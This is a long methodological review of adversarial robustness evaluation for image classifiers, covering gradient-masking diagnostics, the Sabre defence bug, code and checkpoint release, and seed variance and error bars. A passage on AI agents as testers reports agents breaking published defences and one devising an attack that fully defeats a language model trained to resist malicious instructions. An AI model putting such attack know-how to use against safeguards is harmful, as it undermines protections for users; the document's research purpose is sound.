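Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline when there are more than two classes, but their results support this warning only for low β, small batches and datasets with many classes. In those settings, if a paper's TRADES baseline is an unstable run, the new method looks ten points better under AutoAttack than it should. Authors therefore need to run these checks on the baseline as well as on their own model.

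### Measurements taken during the attack

Some diagnostics look at the path PGD takes instead of only the result. To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used an existing measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\rVert_1 - \left\langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\right\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k steps, and ℓ is the loss. The formula estimates how much further the attack could have raised the loss within its budget if the gradient at its final position held everywhere. Suppose the budget is 8 and the attack has brightened a single pixel by 8. If the gradient there is 0.05, brightening the pixel still raises the loss, so the value is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the attack ended in the right place. If the gradient is −0.05, darkening the pixel would raise the loss, so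 the value is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the attack has probably moved in the wrong direction.

In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. Whenever FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the next ten training batches. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. However, FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it can't detect the masking that very large class scores cause.

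Durgule (2026) concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss rose in much the same way over 20 PGD steps and differed by only 0.052 at the end.

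This comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two networks had similar accuracies at that budget (73.0% and 75.3%), so one would expect similar curves.

Durgule measured how closely gradient directions agreed at successive steps, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust network, trained at 0.2. Li and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of masking, so either this sign is unreliable or the second network is partly masked. Durgule's results can't settle which, because the evaluation used 20-step PGD, the same attack as in training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing only with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness. Running Square Attack on both networks would help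 distinguish these explanations.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the three networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The step count adds information about how quickly a model fails, but the share of images that are never misclassified is close to what robust accuracy already measures.

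### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic tests for faulty attacks. Each test corresponds to a particular fault and comes with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use a smooth substitute (BPDA) |
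| Unstable predictions | The loss varies a lot between nearly identical images | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real defence | Attack the full defence |
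| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the attack's loss |

Four of these give a plain yes or no for each image. The other two need a threshold. For unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss L₀ at an image with the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

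The indicator uses 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and triggers if V, the average relative difference in loss, reaches 10%. For example, suppose there are only four points, with losses of 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, and the loss at the image is 0.50. The relative differences are 10%, 0%, 20% and 50%, so V is 20% and the indicator triggers. The exact threshold hardly matters for the models tested, because V averaged 41% and 100% for the two with noisy losses and was close to zero for all the others.

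For incomplete optimisation, they define the loss so that the attacker wants to lower it, and write L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ for the lowest loss found up to step i. They then calculate what share of the attack's total progress came in the last k of its n steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

The indicator triggers if D, the share of the attack's total progress made in the last ten steps, is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss starts at 4.0, falls to 1.5 after 40 steps and reaches 1.0 after 50. Then D is 0.5/3.0, or about 17%, and the attack needs more steps. A ten-step attack, such as ten-step PGD, triggers the indicator whenever it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole attack and D is therefore 100%.

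Using the silent success indicator, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image on the attack path even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Anyone who used this code may have overestimated a model's robustness, even if they used it correctly.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, applied the fixes that the indicators suggested, and measured accuracy again.

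| Defence | Main indicators triggered | Accuracy under the original attack | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
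| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, so even the 9% robust accuracy it measured may be too high. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators. One tested an ordinary network, which had 0% robust accuracy, and the other tested an adversarially trained network, which had 48%.

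These results are encouraging, but they don't test the indicators independently. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already shown that the defences' evaluations were wrong, and they set the two thresholds using the same models. The evidence for deep neural rejection is stronger, since nobody had broken that defence before.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six other robust models, five from RobustBench, with two of AutoAttack's components. For every model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, and for one model it failed on all ten. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not follow up with a repaired attack that lowered the models' accuracy. An attack that gets stuck with no limit on the change to the image may still work well at 8/255, and additional attacks have barely lowered the scores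 of RobustBench's leading models. The failures are a good reason to try a different loss, but they don't show that the published figures are far too high.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on a real model, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by building a modified model that certainly has an adversarial example and running the same attack on it. They call this the binarization test, because the modified model has only two classes. For each test image, it works as follows:

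1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run the copies through the defended model without its last layer, the one that calculates the class scores.
3. Train a new last layer to label the copies "inside" or "edge". If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the paper's original attack on the new model, starting from the unaltered image. The attack succeeds if it finds an allowed change that the model labels "edge".

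Every edge copy is an adversarial example for the new model, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%. Because only the last layer is new, most faults that hinder an attack on the original model should also hinder it here.

The test can be too easy or too hard. If the "edge" region is large, even random guessing finds it, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a purely random attack with about as many tries as the real one. They advise authors to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until their attack almost always succeeds. This gives authors some freedom to find a version their attack can pass, so readers also need to see the random attack's success rate, because passing means little if random guessing succeeds nearly as often.

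Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack has to find an edge copy that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely reacts to the new model's images. In the inverted version, the attack therefore has to find a change that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, including some of the thirteen in the previous section. For eleven of the defences tested, the original attacks failed it. Two of these eleven defences were still unbroken.

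The first was a training method with a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its designers' attack found the planted example in 4% of cases. Zimmermann and colleagues found that this was because the evaluation code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. They froze these statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The new attack found the planted example in 100% of cases and reduced the model's accuracy to 1% or less.

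The second was a detector with a claimed accuracy of 99%. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

For all thirteen defences, a better attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Four of these better attacks still failed the test. An attack that fails the test can still refute a robustness claim, because a critic only needs to find enough adversarial examples. To support the claim, the designers of a defence need an attack strong enough that its failures are evidence of robustness. Every original evaluation in the sample was flawed, so the results can't show how often the test would wrongly flag a sound one.

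### Passing every check

The basic checks compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. For example, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that defences that make random choices were the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. PGD also does badly on these defences unless it averages over the random choices. If PGD breaks 30% of the images and the black-box attack breaks 20%, the results are in the expected order, but a better attack might break all the images.

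Some papers still treat a list of passed checks as proof. *MPD-SGR* (2025) studies spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses with no usable gradient, so attacks have to rely on approximate gradients. The paper applies five tests for gradient masking and concludes that there is none. It finds, for example, that PGD beats FGSM and that accuracy falls to chance at large budgets. Passing these tests rules out some badly broken attacks, but it does not show that the approximate gradients are good enough to find most adversarial examples at the budget in the claim.

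Two flawed evaluations also passed the binarization test. In one, the test was too easy, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack itself worked and got a perfect score, but the designers had set it to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake and so raised the measured accuracy. The test could not detect this because the modified model always classifies the unaltered image correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to a program in which every part works but one passes the wrong input to another.

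A report can sensibly use the checks as a veto. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, failing any of four checks blocks the robustness claim for that row of the results, while passing all four only allows the claim to go forward. All 50 rows passed, but the checks covered only one image per combination of seed and model version, so an attack that failed on many other images could still have passed.

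## Releasing code and checkpoints

A failed sanity check shows that the attack missed adversarial examples, but readers usually need the code and the trained model to find out why. With both, they can also try attacks developed after the paper came out. Many teams release something, but often too little for anyone else to test the defence.

### What a usable release contains

In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for the full source code, an installation guide that covers all the other software the code needs, the trained model, and a one-line script that classifies an input with the whole defence. They treat the code as the definitive description of a defence, because a conference paper of about eight pages rarely has room for every detail.

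The script is mainly for critics, who first need a simple and correct way to put in one image and get the final answer, whereas the defence's designers usually want code that evaluates thousands of images quickly. If the defence consists of a filter, a network and a detector, the script has to run all three. Otherwise a critic may attack only the network and learn little about the defence.

Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) introduced a general checklist for code repositories that became part of the NeurIPS 2020 code submission process. Such checklists typically cover dependencies, training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a table of results with the exact command that produces each number. Critics can check their copy of a defense against the table before attacking it. If the table lists 85% clean accuracy and the copy gets 78%,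 the copy is not the system in the paper, and an attack on it is weak evidence about the paper's claim.

### Why training code is not enough

A critic who has only the training code must train the model before testing it, and adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues consider releasing the model as important as releasing the code, especially when some researchers lack the resources to train it themselves.

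Retraining also produces a different model, so only a test of the original weights can settle a dispute about the published results. A new seed alone can cause gradient masking, as it did with TRADES. If a critic retrains a model with a published robust accuracy of 20% and measures 10%, the designers can reply that the critic had an unlucky run. If the critic measures 20%, the published model may still have masked gradients.

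The released checkpoint has to be the one evaluated in the paper. A team may have a better model by the time it publishes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that releasing a different model is much less useful, because its results may not match those in the paper.

### Choices to record

A training run of 100 epochs, or passes through the data, can produce 100 different checkpoints. Robustness may rise or fall between them, and choosing the one with the highest PGD accuracy can favour a checkpoint with masked gradients. The team should report which epoch the released checkpoint comes from and how they chose it.

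It should also state which images the team used to choose the checkpoint. If a team attacks all 100 checkpoints on the test images and reports the best result, the figure will tend to be slightly too high, because some checkpoints do well on those particular images by chance. Setting aside some training images for choosing the checkpoint avoids this.

Several other choices can change the result even if the weights are correct.

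| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Final or averaged weights | Averaging the weights over many updates gives a different model from the last update |
| Batch normalisation settings | If the statistics change during an attack, the model can look far more robust than it is |
| Input scaling | The scale determines how many brightness steps a budget allows |
| Settings outside the network | A checkpoint may not include a filter's strength or a detector's threshold |
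| Software versions | Old code often fails with current libraries |
| Version of the code | Designers may change the code after publication |

### The cost of rebuilding a defence

Most of the ICLR 2018 defences lacked complete public code. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer re-implementing defences than testing the re-implementations. A defence's designers could also blame a successful attack on a mistake in the re-implementation.

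Papers in other parts of machine learning also leave out details needed to reproduce their results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce results from 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the difference does not measure the effect of help alone.

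Public checkpoints avoid most of this work. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with published robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, using attacks in three norms. RobustBench had ranked these models only by their robustness to ℓ∞ changes. Bunzel could compare models across all four RobustBench categories (98 and 20 models for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet) without training any, because the leaderboard already held standardised results.

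### The bug in Sabre

Sabre is a defence that filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024. Sabre's designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the designers' code.

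The paper itself contained warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The designers replied that the filter also removes noise from clean recordings, and that a theoretical limit on accuracy does not guarantee that any given attack will reach it. The second point is true, but it means their attack missed adversarial examples that must exist.

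The cause was visible only in the code. Sabre's filter has a usable gradient, but the evaluation code applied BPDA, a workaround for steps without one, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. In effect, the designers tested Sabre against an attacker with less information than a white-box attacker has.

Carlini removed BPDA and reran the designers' evaluation. Accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0%. The designers accepted the result but changed the defence, then released two more versions, each with a new fault. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

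| Version | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA discarded a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

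The second result was harder to settle because the designers could not provide a trained CIFAR-10 model. Carlini trained one with their code, and they replied that the defence needed different adjustments for that model. In late May they released a checkpoint along with several corrections, and he broke the third version on the day of the last correction.

Nobody outside the team that designed Sabre can tell which code produced the figures in its paper. The designers first said that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and that they had accidentally left it out of the first release. They later removed the rounding and said the new code matched the original experiments. But when Carlini ran that code with the PGD attack it included, accuracy was 100%, compared with 93% in the paper. A permanent copy of the code and weights, saved when the team ran its experiments, would have prevented this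 dispute.

The designers also said that they had left testing attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work. This explains why they did not look for a stronger attack, but their paper had claimed robustness to adaptive attacks. They did not confirm the fourth result, although Carlini sent them the adversarial examples.

### How much released code still runs

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of whether others can use released defence code. They needed a large collection of defences that ran before they could measure whether AI systems can break published defences.

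| Stage | Papers left | Why they removed the others |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints from the past ten years | 612,495 | |
| Automatic selection by topic | Just over 10,000 | Probably not about adversarial machine learning |
| Selection with a language model | 1,652 | Probably not about defences |
| Check for code links, then manual selection | 211 | No link to code, not a defence, or too similar to another defence |
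| Attempt to run the code | 46 | The code did not work after a few hours |

The 46 remaining papers correspond to 40 code repositories. They yielded 51 implementations, because some papers describe several defences and other researchers had re-implemented some of them.

Dividing 46 by 1,652 does not give the share of defence papers with working code, about 3%, because the language model filter was deliberately permissive and let through many papers that were not about defences, and the manual selection removed near-duplicates even if their code was fine. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many papers they dropped for each reason, so the fall from 1,652 to 211 does not measure how often authors share code.

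The fall from 211 to 46 is more informative, because all 211 papers had code available. Carlini and colleagues could not get the code for 165 of them (78%) to work, mostly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions for installing the software or training a new model. They stress that this does not make the papers wrong, since in many cases the team just failed to set up a suitable software environment. Someone with more time, or with help from the designers, might have succeeded.

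This failure rate may not apply to papers on robust training. The researchers kept only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. These variants often use ordinary networks, which should be easier to run than defences with unusual components. But if a paper on robust training doesn't release a checkpoint, others have to train the model themselves, which takes a lot of compute.

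### AI agents as testers

Carlini and colleagues used an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and try again, to attack each defence. They gave the agent the defence's code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it had to return altered versions of the images. The attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

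The researchers also tested the agents on 24 published defences that the creators of a teaching course had rewritten to make the code easy to analyse. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented a later version of *AutoAdvExBench* at ICML, with newer models and a combination of several agents. The table includes results from both versions.

| Agent | Original research code | Teaching code |
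|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Messy code probably explains part of the gap between the two columns. In the earlier version, the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to turn each defence into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities. It did this for 31 of the 51 implementations. When it failed, the most common reason was that the code altered the image in complicated ways. It obtained usable gradients for 22 implementations and attacked 11 successfully with PGD. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an older machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

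But some of the defences in the first column are robust. TRADES keeps about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is more than half its clean accuracy (about 42%), so even a very good attack would count as a failure and a score of 100% is out of reach. The agents were also weaker than AutoAttack on this model. The lowest accuracy they reached was 57.2%, on their 1,000 images.

Some agents may have seen published attacks during training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, broke two versions of Sabre after Carlini had published his own attacks on them. Carlini and colleagues think such exposure had little effect overall, because success rates did not rise significantly when they gave the agents the relevant attack papers. Giving the agents the paper describing the defence did not help either, which supports the 2019 checklist's emphasis on code.

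These scores are from 2025, and newer agents probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed an attack that succeeded 100% of the time against a language model trained to resist malicious instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated attack. An attempt on one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 at the prices in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Such cheap testing gives designers another reason to release working code, although an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

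### Objections to release

Companies often object that their code is proprietary or depends on internal software. Pineau and colleagues reply that many industry authors at NeurIPS 2019 provided code. A company can also release only the weights if its defence is an ordinary network with a standard public architecture, and RobustBench accepts checkpoints privately. Outsiders could then check the robust accuracy, but not whether the new training method was responsible for it.

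Confidential training data raises a similar problem, and Pineau and colleagues suggest adding results on a public dataset. This problem is rare in robust training, since most papers already use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Another objection is that releasing code achieves little if hardly anyone can afford to run it. Pineau and colleagues point out that other researchers reproduced two expensive systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months of their release. For robustness claims, releasing the checkpoint is a better answer, because a critic can then attack the model without paying to train it.

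The last objection is that shared code spreads mistakes. Anyone who ran Sabre's original evaluation would have repeated its bug, but someone who wrote a new attack from the paper's description might have avoided it. Pineau and colleagues agree that independent re-implementation is valuable, but argue that having the original code makes a result much easier to check.

Rewriting code can also introduce mistakes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that developers of public attack libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, which leads to bugs or weaker attacks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, corrected bugs in existing tools, and these corrections alone raised attack success by up to 28%.

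A released checkpoint lets critics test the exact model in the paper with an attack they write themselves. If their result differs from the published one, they can compare the two attack programs to find the cause.

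## Reporting the number of training runs and the uncertainty

A released checkpoint comes from one training run, but a paper on robust training usually claims more broadly that its method produces more robust models than another method. To support that claim, it has to show that the difference would probably appear again with new seeds and new test images.

### What the forms ask for

NeurIPS says authors should explain how they calculated their error bars and what they assumed, for example that the errors follow a normal distribution. They should also say whether a bar shows the standard deviation, which describes the spread of individual runs, or the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average. Authors may answer "N/A" to this checklist question only if their paper has no experiments.

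For its 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) asked authors whether they describe how they set seeds in enough detail for others to replicate the results. The form also has the items described earlier on the number of runs, measures of variation and statistical tests. For the 2027 conference, AAAI requires authors to upload the completed checklist, and the reviewers' judgement of reproducibility counts towards the final decision.

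Neither NeurIPS nor AAAI sets a minimum number of seeds. In its *Reproducibility Checklist*, the ACL 2021 conference on language processing asked authors to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, but did not require a particular number. IJCAI's six items on experiments cover code, hyperparameters and computing infrastructure, but not runs.

Some authors offer a fixed seed in place of error bars. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, a paper on a new attack, answered "No" to the NeurIPS question because of limited computing resources, and added that their method gives consistent results when the seed is fixed. A fixed seed helps others repeat the same run, which *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) calls a "narrow form of reproducibility", but it doesn't show what would happen with a different seed.

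Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the growth of these detailed rules as "statistics creep", although he agrees that researchers should check whether a result is stable. His example of a stable result is training a neural network for classification. Adversarial training is often stable too, but the TRADES runs that lost half their robustness with a new seed were also training a classifier.

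### Three sources of variation

A result such as "55.0% ± 0.5" could describe variation from the training seed, the test images or the attack.

The training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the images and any random cropping or flipping. It may also fix the starting point of the attack used in training, as it did for some of the classifiers in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026). Authors can measure how much results vary with the seed only by retraining the model with different seeds.

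The test images matter because they are a sample. If a model classifies a share p of N images correctly under attack, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 55% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 0.50 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.57 points for 1,000. The 95% intervals are about ±1 and ±3 points. Researchers often use fewer images because strong attacks are slow. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images for each defence, which gives a standard error of about 5 points at 55%. Authors can calculate these figures from results they already have.

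The attack also adds randomness through its starting points or, in Square Attack, through the changes it tries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated an attack with three seeds on eleven image classifiers. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 points for any one classifier and 0.3 points for the average over all eleven.

Averaging accuracy over attack runs is a mistake because an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in every run. If three attack runs on the same model give accuracies of 55.2%, 55.0% and 54.8%, the robust accuracy is at most 54.8%, not 55.0% ± 0.2.

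None of these error bars includes the error from using a weak attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), models trained with a new one-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap of almost nine points is far larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.6 points for the same method at 2/255 and 10/255.

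### How much training runs differ

When training is stable, recent papers mostly report standard deviations of less than one percentage point. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained with ten-step PGD and three seeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% ± 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 23.78% ± 0.08 on CIFAR-100. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists the results of five runs separately for a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Listing each run is especially useful because readers can calculate whatever statistic they want.

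Readers sometimes can't tell what a reported spread means. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports spreads from 0.2 to 0.7 for four methods over three runs. These are variances according to the table's caption but standard deviations according to the text. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so a variance of 0.7 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.84.

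Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed with a measured standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.16 to 1.9.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. One of the ten TRADES runs with β = 6 and a batch size of 128 had masked gradients. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of three runs will have the problem. When some runs fail and others don't, an average with an error bar describes neither group, so authors should report each run separately.

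A related field shows how misleading a single seed can be. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) studies methods that make it harder to retrain a released model for harmful purposes. It compares two of them, RepNoise and BECON, by a harmfulness score, where lower is better. The results for one of the attack settings were:

| Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
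| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |

With only the first seed, RepNoise looks much better, but BECON did better with both of the others.

The variation can be even larger for certified robustness, which a mathematical proof guarantees. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. These figures don't apply to robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but they are a reason not to assume that one measure of robustness is stable because another is.

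### A claimed gain of half a point

Suppose an older method averages 55.0% robust accuracy, a new one averages 55.5%, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points for both. The 95% interval for a method's true average is

$$\bar{z} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where z̄ is the average over n runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses this formula with three or four seeds. For its main classifier, it first averages each seed's results over three test suites, so that four training runs count as four observations and not twelve.

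The claim concerns the difference between the methods, which has its own interval:

| Runs of each method | Interval for one method's average | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.75 | ±0.68 |
| 5 | ±0.37 | ±0.44 |
| 10 | ±0.21 | ±0.28 |

With three runs, the true gain could be anywhere from −0.18 to 1.18 points, so the new method may be no better than the old one. With five, the interval is 0.06 to 0.94, which just excludes zero. The separate intervals for the two methods still overlap in that case, so checking whether error bars overlap is not a reliable substitute for calculating the difference. (With three runs, the interval for the difference is narrower than the one for a single average because it draws on all six runs to estimate the spread.)

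One run of each method is not enough to calculate such an interval. If the methods were equally good and the standard deviation were 0.3 points, the new one would still score at least half a point higher about 12% of the time. Reporting the best of three runs instead of their average makes this worse, because it raises the result by about 0.25 points, half the claimed gain.

The best run may also have scored highest because of the particular test images used. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites Jordan's 2023 study of ordinary accuracy, in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second.

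The interval for one method's average also depends on what "± 0.3" means. It is ±0.75 if 0.3 is the standard deviation of three runs, and ±1.29 if it is the standard error. NeurIPS advises authors who haven't verified that their errors are normally distributed to report a two-sigma error bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. With three runs, an interval of two standard errors either side of the average covers the true value only about 82% of the time, even if the errors are normal.

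*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* says that its method, AAER, consistently improves robustness under AutoAttack. At the first of four budgets on CIFAR-100, N-FGSM, a one-step training method, scored 22.68% ± 0.25 alone and 22.93% ± 0.10 with AAER. The same arithmetic puts this gap of 0.25 points at about 1.6 standard errors. With three runs of each method, the gap would need to be about 2.8 standard errors for the confidence interval to exclude zero. At the last budget, N-FGSM alone fell to 0%, while N-FGSM with AAER kept 3.46% ± 0.14, so the evidence that AAER prevents this collapse is much stronger than the evidence for a gain at the first budget.

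### Comparing models on the same images

A half-point difference can be detectable on the CIFAR-10 test set, even though the standard error for 10,000 images is 0.50 points, because papers normally test both models on the same images. Images that are easy for both models or hard for both don't affect the difference. If the two models were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.70 points, which is larger than the gain.

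The University of Edinburgh course notes *error bars* therefore recommend a paired comparison. The researcher calculates the difference between the two models on each image, averages these differences, and checks whether the average is several standard errors from zero. According to the notes, one can be sure which model is better without knowing precisely how good either is.

The difference in robust accuracy between two models depends only on the images where exactly one of them withstands the attack. If, out of N test images, only the new model withstands the attack on b images and only the old model does on c, the gain is (b − c)/N and its standard error is about √(b + c)/N. In both rows below, the new model is ahead by 50 images out of 10,000, or half a percentage point.

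| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 175 | 0.20 points | 2.5 |
| 825 | 775 | 0.40 points | 1.25 |

The first result is fairly convincing and the second is not, but a paper that reported only the accuracies would give 55.0% and 55.5% for both. Authors can let readers run this test by publishing a file that lists, for each image, whether each model withstood the attack.

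A paired test on images compares two checkpoints, not two training methods. Even if the new checkpoint is clearly better, the improvement may be due to a lucky random seed. A claim about the method still needs several training runs, with each run counted as one observation.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which AAAI gives as an example, is of little use with so few runs. With three pairs of results, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, however large the improvement. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six pairs. Authors who can do only three or five runs could use the t-interval above and state that it assumes roughly normal variation.

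### The cost of more runs

The main argument for single runs is that adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With seven PGD steps, five runs need about as much as forty runs of ordinary training, and five runs of the baseline need the same amount again. Few teams could retrain the largest models on RobustBench, some of which used hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A strict minimum number of seeds could shut smaller groups out of this research or push them towards weaker training attacks.

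Limited compute is a weaker reason to skip repeated runs when models are small. Several of the papers above trained three or five ResNet-18-sized networks, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* used three seeds for a WideResNet-28-10, although its one-step training takes much less compute than PGD training. A team with a very large model can therefore use each method to train a small network several times and the large one once. The small runs show whether the gain is larger than the variation between seeds for the small network, but they don't measure that variation for the large model. Even with the same small architecture and training method, the standard deviation above was 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on CIFAR-100.

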